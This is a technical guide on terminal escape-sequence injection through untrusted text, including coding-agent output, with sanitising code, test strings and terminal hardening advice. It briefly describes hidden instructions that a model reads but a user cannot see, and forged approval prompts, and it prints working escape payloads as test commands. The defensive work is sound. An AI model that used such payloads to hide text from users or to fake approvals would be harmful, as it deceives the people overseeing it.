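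The best argument for making the printing program responsible is that it can distinguish untrusted text from the rest, while the terminal receives only one stream of bytes. The fix can also be small. The core of the patch in *Escape terminal special characters in kubectl* (Leadbeater, 2022) is a single line that makes the escape character and the carriage return visible. The whole patch adds 139 lines, including tests and the changes needed to call the escaping code, though it still lets backspaces through.

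Several maintainers have rejected this argument. Microsoft did not consider raw output from `nslookup`, its tool for looking up internet host names, a vulnerability. The developers of `top` were not very concerned, because Linux offers other ways to hide a process. That reason does not apply to a terminal flaw that runs a command. It also does not account for containers. On the host computer, `top` displays processes inside a Docker container, so an attacker in the container can choose text that appears outside it (dgl.cx, 2023). Version 4 of `top` filters its output, but in 2023 many Linux distributions still used version 3.

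Git's developers took a middle course with messages from a server, which Git prints after the word "remote:". Debian's *CVE-2024-52005* records that they moved the proposed patches to a public mailing list. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-52005* rates the flaw as moderate because it mainly affects informational messages. That reason is fair when people only glance at the messages, but it would be a poor reason to rate a similar flaw in a coding agent as moderate, because the user may act on what the agent prints.

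Leadbeater makes a strong case, in notes on kubectl, that terminal makers are responsible too. A printed escape character is only a nuisance unless a flaw in the terminal turns it into a command, and fixing that flaw protects the user from every program that doesn't filter its output. However, the developer of the terminal Terminology declined to treat its vulnerable default behaviour as a security problem, and Leadbeater advises against using the terminal.

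Mitchell Hashimoto, Ghostty's creator, thinks that fixing sequences one at a time is not enough. On Hacker News, he suggested letting a shell restrict what the terminal will accept from each program, so that `cat` might be allowed colours and nothing else. A commenter whom another user identified as Kitty's maintainer objected that the shell would still need full powers and could not know what each program requires. He wanted shells to recognise terminal replies instead of reading them as typed input, which would address echoback but not forged text. Hashimoto's restriction would help with `cat`, but a coding agent needs cursor movement for its own display, so the agent would have to apply the restriction separately to each piece of untrusted text.

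Model developers can protect the many small scripts that nobody maintains. A provider could remove control characters from answers by default and keep them only for programs that request them. But the provider doesn't know whether an answer will appear in a terminal, a web page or a file. Neither its filter nor better model training would cover text that an agent prints directly.

The printing program's developers should therefore act first by filtering its output, since that works in every terminal and covers text from every source. Terminal makers should fix echoback flaws without waiting for them, because users will always run some program that does not filter. A provider's filter is a useful extra precaution, mainly for scripts like the first rated set-up.

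### Evidence of real attacks

Researchers have shown that these attacks can work, but it is unclear whether criminals have used model output against real users' terminals. Vulnerability records offer only a little help. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds an exploitation status to many of them:

| Flaw | Status | Date of the entry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mattermost | none | 26 March |
| OpenClaw | none | 14 April |
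| iTerm2, SSH helper | demonstration published | 20 April |
| Claude HUD | none | 19 May |

CISA made each entry within a few days of the record's publication, as VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026) shows for OpenClaw. "None" therefore reflects what was known then, not a later search for victims. The two GCVE records also include EPSS, a statistical estimate of the chance that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In October it was 0.2% for iTerm2 and 0.3% for Mattermost. Each forecast covers a single flaw, and neither flaw depends on a language model.

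The number of known flaws is no better a guide. An index of MITRE's CWE-150 category lists 156, but they include a login bypass in power-management software that has nothing to do with terminals.

A lack of reports would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack may erase its traces from the screen. In a demonstration against the monitoring tool Inspektor Gadget, a container read the system's password file and then created a file whose name contained codes that move the cursor. Printing that name overwrote part of the earlier line, so the operator saw the name of a harmless file instead of the password file's.

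A team can search its stored transcripts and logs for such attempts. Colour codes are common in ordinary command output, so cursor movements, clipboard writes and terminal queries in text from outside are better signs of an attack. In JSON logs, the search has to include the escaped form `\u001b` as well as the raw escape byte.

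## Sanitising model output before it is printed

Most of these attacks fail if one short function sanitises all untrusted text before it reaches the terminal. The function is easy to write, but developers often call it at the wrong point or omit some of the characters it should handle.

### The order of the steps

1. Decode the text once, from bytes to characters and out of JSON or whatever other format it arrived in.
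2. Sanitise each untrusted field at the point where the program prints it.
3. Add the program's own colours, labels and cursor movements around the result.

This Python function does the second step:

```python
def show(text):
    out = ""
    for c in text.replace("\r\n", "\n"):
        n = ord(c)
        if n < 32 and c not in "\n\t" or n == 127:
            out += "^" + chr(n ^ 64)      # escape becomes ^[
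        elif 128 <= n < 160:
            out += f"\\x{n:02x}"          # single-character CSI becomes \x9b
        elif 0xD800 <= n < 0xE000:
            out += "\ufffd"               # half of a broken character
        else:
            out += c
    return out
```

A program that wants a file name in red then uses the first of these lines, not the second:

```python
print("\x1b[31m" + show(name) + "\x1b[0m")
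print(show("\x1b[31m" + name + "\x1b[0m"))
```

The second line displays the program's own colour codes as text. A developer who sees this may want to change the function to allow colour codes, but that would also allow the attacker's.

When kubectl prints events, Leadbeater's patch sanitises the type, reason, object name and message separately and leaves the tabs between the columns alone. For `kubectl describe`, it builds the whole line and then sanitises it. This would not work in a program that colours its lines, because sanitising would also disable the colour codes.

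Sanitising model output when it arrives is less safe than sanitising it just before printing, because later code may decode it again. It also alters the stored copy, which a web page or an investigator may need in its original form. Embrace The Red recommends showing control characters as visible text by default and offering raw output only as an option.

### Four methods on one string

This command tests three ways of moving the cursor back one place:

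`printf '\303\2511\033[D2\b3\302\233D4\n'`

The text is `é` followed by the digits `1` to `4`, with a control that moves the cursor left between each digit and the next. These controls are, in order, an escape sequence, a backspace and a single-character form of the same escape sequence. Each control that works makes the next digit overwrite the one before it. If none works, all four digits stay visible.

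The table applies when the first method uses a question mark as its placeholder, the second recognises only sequences starting with the escape character, and the fourth replaces whatever it rejects with `�`.

| Method | Bytes sent to the terminal | Screen, if the terminal accepts the single-character form |
|---|---|---|
| None | c3 a9 31 1b 5b 44 32 08 33 c2 9b 44 34 | `é4` |
| Replace the escape byte | c3 a9 31 3f 5b 44 32 08 33 c2 9b 44 34 | `é1?[D4` |
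| Delete recognised sequences | c3 a9 31 32 08 33 c2 9b 44 34 | `é14` |
| Show control characters | c3 a9 31 5e 5b 5b 44 32 5e 48 33 5c 78 39 62 44 34 | `é1^[[D2^H3\x9bD4` |
| Allow only printable characters, newline and tab | c3 a9 31 ef bf bd 5b 44 32 ef bf bd 33 ef bf bd 44 34 | `é1�[D2�3�D4` |

The first two methods let the backspace and the single-character sequence through. The second also gives the most misleading result, because `é14` looks like ordinary text.

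| Method | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the escape byte | every sequence that starts with that byte | backspace, carriage return, single-character sequences | leftovers such as `[D` |
| Delete recognised sequences | the sequences its author thought of | everything else, including sequences that the deletion creates | no trace of an attack; needs updating |
| Show control characters | all of them, if the list includes the single-character forms | invisible and direction-changing Unicode | clutter in output that used colour |
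| Allow only printable characters | everything not on the list | depends on the definition of "printable" | can damage other languages; loses the identity of what it replaced |

Showing control characters is the best default for a coding agent. It stops the terminal from acting on them and lets a user who suspects a problem see them. If a test program's colours make the output hard to read, the agent can delete ordinary colour codes first and then run `show` on the rest. It should not delete them in an approval prompt, because the displayed value could then differ from the real one, as in Deno.

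### Whether replacing the escape byte is enough

Several terminals in common use recognise escape sequences that do not start with byte 1b, so replacing that byte does not remove every sequence. Trail of Bits calls this replacement the simplest fix because, it says, all escape sequences recognised by modern terminals start with 1b.

ASCII's control characters, known as C0, have a second set called C1. These are the 32 characters from U+0080 to U+009F, and they include one-character versions of the openings that normally need an escape:

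| Character | Usual opening | C1 form | C1 form in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 1b 5b | U+009B | c2 9b |
| OSC | 1b 5d | U+009D | c2 9d |
| DCS | 1b 50 | U+0090 | c2 90 |
| APC | 1b 5f | U+009F | c2 9f |

Leadbeater found that Kitty, WezTerm and terminals built on VTE, the library behind GNOME Terminal, accept C1 characters by default. BASHing data 2's *Beware these characters in a terminal* (2025) tested all 32 in sakura, another VTE terminal, by printing each one between `AB` and `CD`. Eleven had a visible effect. OSC, DCS and APC each hid everything that followed, including the newline. The author, who audits data files, had found almost all of the C0 and C1 characters in real text, mostly left behind by failed conversions between encodings. A C1 character on the screen therefore doesn't always indicate an attack.

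The blog says that C1 CSI is inserted invisibly and hides the next character. That character was `C`, and CSI followed by `C` moves the cursor one place right, so the terminal was probably carrying out a complete instruction.

xterm ignored the C1 characters in the same test. KDE's terminal, Konsole, began to accept them somewhere between versions 20 and 22, according to Heckenbach (2023), in *Problems with C1 control codes (U+0080 through U+009F)*. GNOME's *Remove C1 support?* is a proposal by the developer who added them to VTE at one person's request and now considers that a mistake, partly because it makes untrusted text harder to filter.

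To check a terminal, a tester can adapt an example from Koblinger (2014), who reported the missing support in VTE:

`printf '\302\23331mred\302\2330m\n'`

If the terminal accepts C1 characters, the word appears in red. Otherwise the user sees something like `31mred0m`.

A team can't rely on the result from its own terminals, because its users may have different ones. Iddio's *Terminal Injection Prevention in Kubernetes Tooling* (2026) shows that even a careful developer can miss C1 characters. Iddio is a gateway that asks a person to approve what AI agents do in Kubernetes. Its filter keeps every character numbered 32 or higher except 127. This removes the escape character, backspace and carriage return but lets all 32 C1 characters through. The filter turns the test string into `é1[D23` followed by a C1 CSI and `D4`, so in a VTE terminal the 4 still overwrites the 3. Also excluding characters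 128 to 159 would fix this.

### Bytes and characters

A filter has to look for C1 controls in decoded characters, because in UTF-8 the bytes 80 to 9f also occur inside ordinary letters. The letter `Û` is encoded as c3 9b, so a filter that deleted every 9b byte would corrupt it.

Felker (2015), in *Re*, a reply on the oss-security mailing list, argues that terminals too should turn bytes into characters before looking for instructions. A terminal set to an older one-byte encoding treats the byte 9b alone as CSI. Koblinger gives xterm, Konsole and PuTTY as examples. If a program sends UTF-8 to such a terminal, even an ordinary `Û` contains a byte that the terminal treats as the start of an instruction. The program's encoding therefore has to match the terminal's.

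Felker also describes an attack that a correct filter can't prevent. Suppose one program prints `©`, which is c2 a9, while another prints `Û1m`, which is c3 9b 31 6d. Both texts are printable. A terminal doesn't keep writes from different programs apart, so it might receive them in this order:

`c3 c2 9b 31 6d a9`

The first and last bytes are now fragments, which terminals usually drop or replace. The four between them are C1 CSI followed by `1m`, the code for bold. Felker saw no reasonable fix on the program's side and recommended that terminals disable C1 controls. An agent can at least send all its output through a single writer, so that its own threads don't interrupt each other in the middle of a character.

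### Which whitespace to allow

The April 2026 revision of CWE-150 recommends restricting model output to printable characters and "allowable whitespace, such as a carriage return or newline". MITRE rates this method's effectiveness as high because it removes every escape code. But text that follows a carriage return can overwrite the line without any escape code. MITRE tells developers to be deliberate about what they allow, and they should leave the carriage return out.

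Bray and Hoffman's *RFC 9839*, an internet standard from August 2025, lists carriage return, newline and tab as the three "useful controls". It covers storing and exchanging text, where carriage return is useful because Windows line endings contain it. A program that prints to a screen can turn each carriage return and newline pair into a plain newline, as `show` does, and then treat any remaining carriage return as a control character.

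The usual reason for keeping carriage returns in sanitised output is to display progress messages. Git prints progress reports from a server, which use carriage returns to update a percentage in place. It splits these messages at each carriage return and puts the label `remote: ` before the next piece. A server can therefore overwrite its own earlier message, but the new one still has the label. An agent that needs progress lines could copy this design.

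The program has to allow newlines in the model's answer, but a newline in a file name lets an attacker add a whole line that seems to come from the program. In fields that should fit on one line, the program can show a newline as `^J`. kubectl's table printer instead cuts the value at the first newline, carriage return or form feed and adds three dots.

### Other languages and invisible characters

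The strictest allowlist accepts only ASCII letters, digits and punctuation. It is easy to check, but users would soon turn it off because it replaces the `é` in `café` with a placeholder and removes Arabic and Chinese text completely.

Bray and Hoffman define a better starting point, a set of characters called Unicode Assignables. It excludes the 62 control characters other than tab, newline and carriage return, the surrogates that UTF-16 uses in pairs to encode single characters, and the code points that Unicode reserves as noncharacters. It keeps the characters of every language and any that future versions of Unicode may add. Developers who adopt it for terminal output should also exclude carriage return.

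Surrogates matter because JSON can contain them. Bray and Hoffman give the example of `\uDEAD`, which is valid JSON but cannot be encoded in UTF-8, and warn that libraries handle it unpredictably. Python's JSON parser accepts it, but printing the result normally raises an error, so one such value in a tool's output could stop an agent.

The subset still contains characters that are invisible or change the direction of text. For example, U+202E can make `abc` display as `cba`. In 2015, Felker considered these characters a low risk because most terminals handled them badly, but thought this could change. Bray and Hoffman exclude only characters that can never represent useful text, and refer developers to stricter rules for human-facing fields.

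Removing all invisible characters from the model's prose would damage it, because ordinary Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner and many emoji depend on a zero-width joiner. The program can keep these two characters in prose and still show the codes for direction overrides and the invisible "tag" characters, which can carry a hidden message. In commands, file paths and web addresses, invisible characters are rarely needed and can hide an important difference between two strings, so the program should show each one by its code, such as `\u{202E}`.

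### Colours from untrusted text

Git's fix for the flaw in its "remote:" messages, described in NIST's *CVE-2024-52005 Detail*, lets colours through. *Sanitize sideband channel messages* (Schindelin, 2025) proposed showing control characters in caret notation, with an exception for colour because some servers already coloured their error messages. Git for Windows had adopted the filter by January 2025, and Git added it in version 2.55, in 2026. Git's release notes confirm the exception for colour.

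Users can change the default for all servers or for particular addresses. Git's documentation lists these values:

| Setting | What the server's text may contain |
|---|---|
| `false` | newline and tab |
| `color` (default) | also colour sequences |
| `cursor` | also cursor movements |
| `erase` | also erasing |
| `true` | everything |

Schindelin considered it highly unlikely that colours could be essential to an attack. In a later message on the Git mailing list, he conceded that they can make text invisible, but argued that attackers find it much harder to hide what they have done if they can't move the cursor.

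Letting colour sequences through is reasonable for Git, where the user is the only reader, but not for coding agents. Trail of Bits used only a colour sequence to hide an instruction from the user, and the model still read it. An agent should therefore not pass untrusted colours through unchanged.

To show coloured test results, an agent can read the colour codes and write its own, using only a few text colours and never setting a background or concealing text. It should also restore the normal colour after each field. Git's code doesn't do this after printing a server's text, so the server's colour can carry over to whatever is printed next.

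### When deletion creates a sequence

Deleting part of a string brings its neighbours together. This harmless example contains an extra escape character, followed by a complete colour reset:

`printf 'one\033\033[m[3Dtwo\n'`

| | Bytes | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 6f 6e 65 1b **1b 5b 6d** 5b 33 44 74 77 6f | `one[3Dtwo` |
| After deleting the bold bytes | 6f 6e 65 1b 5b 33 44 74 77 6f | `two` |

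Deleting one control sequence can create another that was not in the original output. For example, the output might contain an escape character, followed by a reset sequence and then `[3D`. Without filtering, the terminal normally ignores the first escape character, carries out the reset and displays `[3D` as text. If a filter deletes the reset, the first escape character is left directly before `[3D`, and together they move the cursor three places left.

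Even a filter that recognises every CSI sequence can still leave an escape sequence behind if it goes through the text only once. Extending the list of sequences, as OpenClaw did, does not solve this. The filter has to run repeatedly until the text stops changing, or a final step has to handle any remaining escape characters. Running `show` after the deletion handles them, and displays `one^[[3Dtwo`.

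Deleting a byte can join the bytes on either side into a control character. For example, deleting `1b` from `c2 1b 9b` leaves `c2 9b`, the C1 form of CSI. Replacing `1b` with a question mark keeps the other two bytes apart. Bray and Hoffman call silent deletion of malformed text a known security risk and recommend rejecting the text or replacing each bad character with `�`.

### When later code decodes the text again

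All four methods rightly leave the printable text `\u001b[31m` unchanged. If code after the filter decodes it, the result contains an escape character that no later step removes.

MITRE tells developers to decode input before checking it and not to decode the same input twice. The result of `show` should therefore go straight to the terminal, without passing through a JSON parser, a template that interprets backslashes, `printf '%b'`, or code that turns `%1b` in a web address back into a byte.

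If a filter writes the escape character as `\x1b`, any later step that decodes backslash escapes will restore it. Such a step leaves `^[` unchanged, so caret notation is preferable for ASCII control characters. C1 characters have no common caret form, so `show` writes them in the form `\x9b`, which is safe only if no later step decodes it.

Python's built-in web server writes all control characters in its log as backslash escapes. Smith (2022), in *Also escape \s in http.server log messages*, made it double any backslash already in the request, so that literal text can't be mistaken for an escape, as it can in OpenClaw's approval prompt. Doubling backslashes suits logs, but it would spoil Windows paths and program code in a coding agent's answers, where highlighting the escapes works better.

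### Streamed output

Models usually send their answers in small pieces, and most programs print each piece as it arrives. A terminal remembers an unfinished sequence between one write and the next:

`printf 'one\033'; printf '[3Dtwo\n'`

The window shows only `two`. A filter that looks for complete sequences in each piece would find none here and let both pieces through.

`show` makes its decision one character at a time, so a split escape sequence doesn't matter to it. The first piece becomes `one^[` and the second stays as it is. Two things can still go wrong at the boundary. A character of several bytes may arrive in halves, and a carriage return may arrive before the newline that belongs to it. This pseudocode handles both:

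```
decoder = UTF-8 decoder that keeps an unfinished character
held = ""

for each chunk:
    text = held + decoder.read(chunk)
    held = ""
    if text ends with a carriage return:
        move that carriage return from text to held
    print show(text)

print show(held + decoder.finish())
```

| Chunk | Kept for later | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| 6f 6e 65 1b | nothing | `one^[` |
| 5b 33 44 74 77 6f c2 | c2 | `[3Dtwo` |
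| 9b 33 44 0d | carriage return | `\x9b3D` |
| 0a | nothing | a newline |

The program needs a separate decoder for each stream. If two tools run at once and share a decoder, part of a character from one tool's output can be joined to part of a character from the other's.

A program that deletes sequences must hold an unfinished one until the rest arrives. An OSC sequence has no fixed length, so an attacker who opens one and never closes it could make the program hold back the rest of the answer. The program therefore needs a limit, after which it prints what it has held as visible text. Git avoids the problem for its colour exception by requiring the whole colour sequence to be present in the text it is processing. If the end is missing, Git prints the escape character as `^[`.

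### What CWE-150 now says about models

MITRE published the revision on 30 April 2026, in version 4.20 of its catalogue. In August 2025, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA had suggested covering language models, and the catalogue's AI working group commented further. The entry now gives "ANSI injection" as another name for the weakness and lists AI among the affected technologies, with no estimate of how common the weakness is in AI systems.

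The entry's example describes an attacker who puts text into a model's training data. The attacks in the published demonstrations were easier because they only required text in a file or page that the model read while working. A team that takes the example literally could wrongly conclude that a model with clean training data is safe.

The entry has two recommendations specific to models. One is the filter for printed output, rated high, and the other is to keep escape codes out of the vocabulary of the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Developers could remove the codes from the text used to build the vocabulary, or break the link between a code and its token number. MITRE thinks this is unlikely to make answers worse, even when a user asks how to change a terminal's colours, presumably because the model can still write the codes in printable form.

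MITRE rates the effectiveness of the tokenizer change as limited because an attacker may still get the model to assemble the code from several tokens. The vocabulary check in garak also misses codes assembled this way.

A provider could go further and prevent the model from outputting the token for byte 1b. The model could still output C1 controls, because the provider can't forbid bytes c2 and 9b, which are also parts of ordinary characters such as `©` and `Û`. Tokenizer changes, like a filter at the provider, would mainly help small scripts that nobody maintains.

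### Regression tests

The first version of Git's filter made control characters visible by adding 64 to their character codes. This works for escape, but delete is 127, and adding 64 gives the byte `0xbf`, which is not valid on its own in UTF-8. A reviewer found the error, which a test could have caught, and Git now prints delete as `^?`.

Git's developers also disagreed about how to write the tests. Schindelin's first test printed a red word and checked that no red reached the screen. Phillip Wood, the reviewer, pointed out that the test would also pass if a typo stopped it from producing any red, and wanted an exact comparison with the expected output. Schindelin replied that exact comparisons often fail after legitimate changes and take days to fix.

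Tests can meet both concerns. Schindelin's second patch repeats the same test with the filter off and checks that the red appears. Leadbeater's test for `kubectl describe` checks that the output contains `^[` and no escape byte. Exact comparison is still right for the sanitising function itself, because its output should never change by accident.

The developer should also send the test strings through the whole program, as with the coloured markers used to trace attacker text, because testing the function alone would miss a field that never passes through it. Static analysis, which MITRE rates as highly effective against this weakness, can help find print statements that bypass the function.

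Caret notation in the first column below stands for real control characters unless the row says otherwise. The expected results are for `show`, with the stricter rules for single-line fields.

| Input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `one^[[3Dtwo` | the same text, visible, with no byte 1b |
| `one^H^H^Htwo` | the same text, visible, with no byte 08 |
| `one^Mtwo` | the same text, visible, with no byte 0d |
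| `one`, a Windows line ending, `two` | two lines and no `^M` |
| byte 7f | `^?` |
| bytes c2 9b 33 44 | `\x9b3D` |
| byte 9b alone | `�` |
| `Û`, `日本語`, `שלום` | no change |
| `one^[^[[m[3Dtwo` | the same text, visible; `one^[[3Dtwo` if the program deletes colours first |
| `one^[` and `[3Dtwo` in separate chunks | `one^[[3Dtwo` |
| bytes c2 and 9b in separate chunks | `\x9b` |
| `^[]0;notes` with no ending, then `more` | both parts visible, and the same window title as before |
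| the ten printable characters `\u001b[31m` | no change |
| JSON containing `\uDEAD` | `�`, and the program keeps running |
| U+202E in a command awaiting approval | `\u{202E}` |
| a file name containing a newline | `^J`, with the name on one line |
| the program's own red label, then `^[[32mtext` | a red label, then `^[[32mtext` in the normal colour |

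## Choosing and configuring the terminal and shell

A user who can't change the program that prints the text can still limit what the terminal and shell do with it. Updating the terminal comes first because an update removes a flaw, while a setting only blocks one way of exploiting it. Apart from making control characters visible, these measures do little against text that hides or overwrites other text.

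### Updating and choosing a terminal

The updated versions are currently 3.7.9 or later for iTerm2 and 0.48.2 or later for Kitty. Linux distributions often add a fix to an old version without adopting the new version number, so on Debian the distribution's security tracker is better evidence than the version number that a terminal has been fixed. Other programs can also contain terminals. Vim and Neovim, for example, include a terminal library called libvterm, which once returned about three characters of an invalid request.

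*Terminal Emulator Security* (2026), a blog post on what users can do about these flaws, suggests using a simple terminal, because support for pictures and 3D effects adds code that an attacker can exploit. The two image-error flaws in Kitty and iTerm2 support this advice. The post also considers Fil-C, a compiler that adds memory checks to C and C++ programs, but Konsole would need all of its roughly 160 libraries recompiled. Fil-C also wouldn't stop echoback, because a terminal can return the attacker's text without making a memory error.

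Leadbeater advises against using Kitty with untrusted text because Kitty accepts C1 controls, the one-character forms of escape sequences, and can't disable them. This matters mainly when the program displaying the text filters the escape character but not C1 controls. If the program filters nothing, an attacker can use ordinary escape sequences in any terminal.

### Turning off title reports

The earlier `notes` test needs one more letter to work for users with vi key bindings:

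`printf '\033]0;inotes\007\033[21t'`

The `i` returns such a shell to insert mode, so the rest of the word appears. Leadbeater uses the same trick in his own test.

| What appears at the prompt | Meaning |
|---|---|
| all or part of `notes` | the terminal reports its title |
| only `l` | the terminal replied but left the title out |
| nothing | the terminal did not reply, or the shell discarded the reply |

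In iTerm2 the setting is "Terminal may report window title", under the profile's Terminal tab, and it should be unchecked. iTerm2's documentation recommends disabling it when communicating with an untrusted party, but mistakenly describes turning the feature off "by enabling this option". The test is worth repeating after an update, since versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 ignored the setting.

The advisory on Ghostty's title flaw suggested that people who couldn't update set a fixed title. This stops an attacker from choosing the title, but tabs no longer show the current directory. The rxvt-unicode manual, quoted in *rxvt-unicode "insecure" setting* (Zimmerman, 2017), describes an "insecure" mode in which the terminal returns arbitrary strings such as the icon name. This mode is off by default and should stay off.

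### Restricting the clipboard and pasting safely

xterm can block clipboard access and keep its other window controls. Guido Berhoerster, on the oss-security mailing list in 2017, recommended listing `GetSelection` and `SetSelection` under `disallowedWindowOps`. His example also sets `allowWindowOps` to `true`, but according to xterm's manual the list applies only when that setting is `false`. A custom list should include `GetWinTitle` and `GetIconTitle` as well, or it will allow title reports. Debian and Ubuntu block all of these operations by default, so their users need to change nothing.

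iTerm2's documentation for version 2.1 calls its setting "Allow clipboard access to terminal apps" and says that it covers both reading and writing. Newer versions may word it differently. Turning it off means that an editor on a server can no longer copy text to the user's own computer. A user who depends on this can keep the feature and rely on bracketed paste, which holds pasted commands at the prompt until the user presses Enter.

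Some people turn bracketed paste off because of a nuisance. If an SSH connection drops while the feature is on, the program that turned it on has no chance to turn it off, and the next paste may include stray markers. iTerm2's Shell Integration scripts detect this and correct it. In other terminals, this command clears the problem:

`printf '\033[?2004l'`

The shell turns the feature on again at its next prompt if it uses it, so there is no need to disable it permanently.

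### Viewing untrusted files

`cat -v file` prints control characters in caret notation, and `tail -f log | cat -v` does the same for a log that is still growing. *Terminal escape sequences*, a post for system administrators, raises the question of why `-v` isn't the default, then notes that it would damage legitimate output. On most Linux systems, `cat -v` also prints `é` as `M-CM-)`, which makes text in many languages unreadable. Vim shows control characters but still displays these letters normally.

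### Making the shell discard replies

A shell can recognise a terminal reply by its opening characters and throw it away. Leadbeater published a way to do this in *Déjà vu*, and this function for `~/.zshrc` works on the same principle:

```zsh
drop-osc() {
  local c
  while read -sk c; do
    case $c in
      $'\a') return ;;
      $'\e') read -sk c; return ;;
    esac
  done
}
zle -N drop-osc
bindkey '\e]' drop-osc
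```

The last line makes Zsh call the function when it receives an escape character followed by `]`, which begins an OSC reply. The function reads and discards one character at a time until it has read a bell character or an escape character followed by a backslash. Nothing from the reply reaches the command line or changes the editing mode.

A small drawback is that pressing Alt+`]` by accident makes the prompt ignore typing until the user presses Ctrl-G, which sends a bell. This happens because Alt+`]` sends the same two characters that start a reply.

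The binding covers only one family of replies:

| Text that the terminal sends | Does this binding discard it? |
|---|---|
| Title or font reply, starting `^[]` | yes |
| DECRQSS reply, starting `^[P` | no; a second binding can, but it takes over Alt+P |
| iTerm2's image error, starting `^[_` | no; a further binding would take over a shortcut for the previous command's last word |
| iTerm2's requests to the forged SSH helper | no; they are plain text with no opening sequence |

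The last two rows list the iTerm2 flaws of 2026, so a user who had installed Leadbeater's binding but skipped updates would have been vulnerable to both.

For Bash, Leadbeater gives two lines for `~/.inputrc`:

```
"\e]": skip-csi-sequence
"\e\\": skip-csi-sequence
```

Bash's built-in function expects a CSI sequence, which ends at its first letter, so it stops after the `l` in the reply `^[]lnotes^[\`, and `notes` still appears at the prompt. The binding prevents the switch to vi's normal mode. That was enough against the Ghostty flaw, but an attacker could still trick the user into pressing Enter.

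Both versions can also miss a reply that arrives in two parts. Suppose a user is logged in to a server that an attacker controls, and the attacker ends the session while the reply is on its way:

| | Characters |
|---|---|
| Complete reply | `^[]lnotes^[\` |
| Read on the server before the session ends | `^[]l` |
| Left for the user's local shell | `notes^[\` |

The local shell never receives `^[]`, so it treats `notes` as typed input. Leadbeater calls this a "torn" read and says it would take careful timing. He recommends keeping the binding as an extra defence after updating.

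Starting the connection with `exec ssh server` prevents this. `exec` replaces the local shell with `ssh`, so when the connection ends, no local shell remains to read any leftover input. *Terminal Emulator Security* suggests this command for connecting to hostile servers.

None of these bindings affect a coding agent's input box, because the agent reads its own input.

### iTerm2's setting for insecure sequences

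iTerm2 has an advanced setting called "Disable potentially insecure escape sequences". In June 2024, Leadbeater reported that it was off by default and that turning it on blocked the title-report flaw in versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1. That is the latest public confirmation of the name, so a user who can't find it should search the Advanced tab for "insecure".

The setting also turns off Shell Integration and some other features, including the automatic correction for bracketed paste. Nguyen's account of the forged SSH helper doesn't mention whether the setting would have stopped that attack. The setting therefore makes sense for someone who regularly displays hostile text and doesn't use those features, but it can't replace an update.

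### What screen, tmux and mosh let through

Many people run their sessions inside another program that acts as a terminal. GNU screen and tmux keep sessions open and divide a window into parts, while mosh replaces SSH on slow or unreliable connections. Each reads the output, works out what the screen should look like and draws the result in the real terminal. In principle this keeps dangerous sequences away from the real terminal, but screen and tmux also have a passthrough feature that can send sequences to it unchanged.

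| Program | Can output reach the real terminal directly? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| screen | yes, if the output wraps its sequences in screen's own pass-through sequence | treat screen as no barrier |
| tmux | not by default since version 3.3 | check that `allow-passthrough` is off |
| mosh | no | nothing further |

`tmux show -gw allow-passthrough` prints tmux's global passthrough setting. Users may have turned it on to display pictures or to let a script set the clipboard, and an old configuration file can keep it on for years. In iTerm2's tmux integration mode, unlike in ordinary tmux, tmux forwards the output and iTerm2 interprets it.

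mosh gives the strongest separation. It runs a terminal emulator on the server and sends the differences between one screen and the next, and the program on the user's computer draws from its own copy of the screen. It protects only remote sessions, so displaying a downloaded file locally carries the same risk as before.

All three still move the cursor, change colours and erase text within their own display, so a forged approval prompt looks the same with or without mosh.

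### Why a container does not protect the terminal outside it

Developers often run a coding agent in a container, which limits the files, processes and network connections the agent can use. But the agent's output still goes to the user's terminal, which runs outside the container with the user's full permissions.

In a demonstration from *Abusing title reporting and tmux integration in iTerm2 for code execution* (vin01, 2024), the user started a container with an ordinary `docker run` command, the container printed some text, and the calculator opened on the host Mac. This required no flaw in Docker. The command didn't connect the keyboard to the container, so iTerm2's replies stayed in the pseudoterminal until the Mac's own shell read them.

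With an interactive agent, the terminal's reply goes into the container first, and any command that runs there stays inside the container. If the agent exits before reading the reply, the shell outside the container receives it instead. Someone who uses containers for safety should therefore still update the terminal and filter the agent's output.

Putting the terminal in the container instead can still expose the user's files. *Terminal Emulator Security* points out that a terminal controls the shell inside it, so if that shell can reach the files for copying to and from servers, an attacker can reach them too. The post suggests using a container that shares only `/tmp`, or another folder set aside for transfers, and using it only to connect to untrusted systems.

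### Testing a terminal with vt-houdini

Leadbeater's vt-houdini collects tests for known terminal flaws. It runs as an SSH server that requires no password. When someone connects, it sends queries to their terminal and reports which flaws it found. The public copy appeared to have stopped by January 2026, so testers now have to run the program from its source code. Running the test inside tmux or mosh also tests that layer, so a direct connection should come first. The reply-discarding bindings don't affect the result, because vt-houdini reads the replies itself.

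vt-houdini is the tester that found Ghostty's title flaw. Mitchell Hashimoto wrote on Hacker News that he had studied Leadbeater's findings, had planned to test Ghostty against them before release, and "quite simply forgot". A terminal developer could avoid this by running vt-houdini automatically before each release.

A clean result shows only that the terminal passed the tests in the collection. In January 2026, *Terminal Emulator Security* reported that the versions of Kitty and Konsole in Debian Trixie had passed. Five months later, Kitty fixed a full echoback flaw that affected versions before 0.47.3. If that range is accurate, the version of Kitty that passed was already vulnerable. The forged SSH helper flaw in iTerm2 would be hard to find in advance with such a collection, because it appears only after a correct series of answers in iTerm2's own protocol. The blog post also recommends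 fuzzing popular terminals, which means sending them large amounts of random and malformed input.

### Costs, and when to avoid the usual terminal

| Restriction | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| No title reports | programs that restore the old title when they exit |
| No clipboard access | copying from an editor on a server |
| iTerm2's setting for insecure sequences | Shell Integration and other features |
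| No passthrough in tmux | pictures, and scripts that set the clipboard |
| `cat -v` | colours, and often accented letters |

Most users would hardly notice the first restriction, so it is a sensible default for everyone. The right clipboard setting depends on how much the user works over SSH. `cat -v` is best kept for text from unknown sources, because users who have to read all output through it will soon stop using it.

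When an agent will build and run an unfamiliar repository, it is worth using a virtual machine that the user deletes afterwards. The user should work in a terminal inside the machine's own window, because connecting over SSH from their usual terminal would display the output in the terminal they wanted to protect. The machine should also hold no passwords or keys that matter elsewhere, since a successful attacker would still control everything in it.

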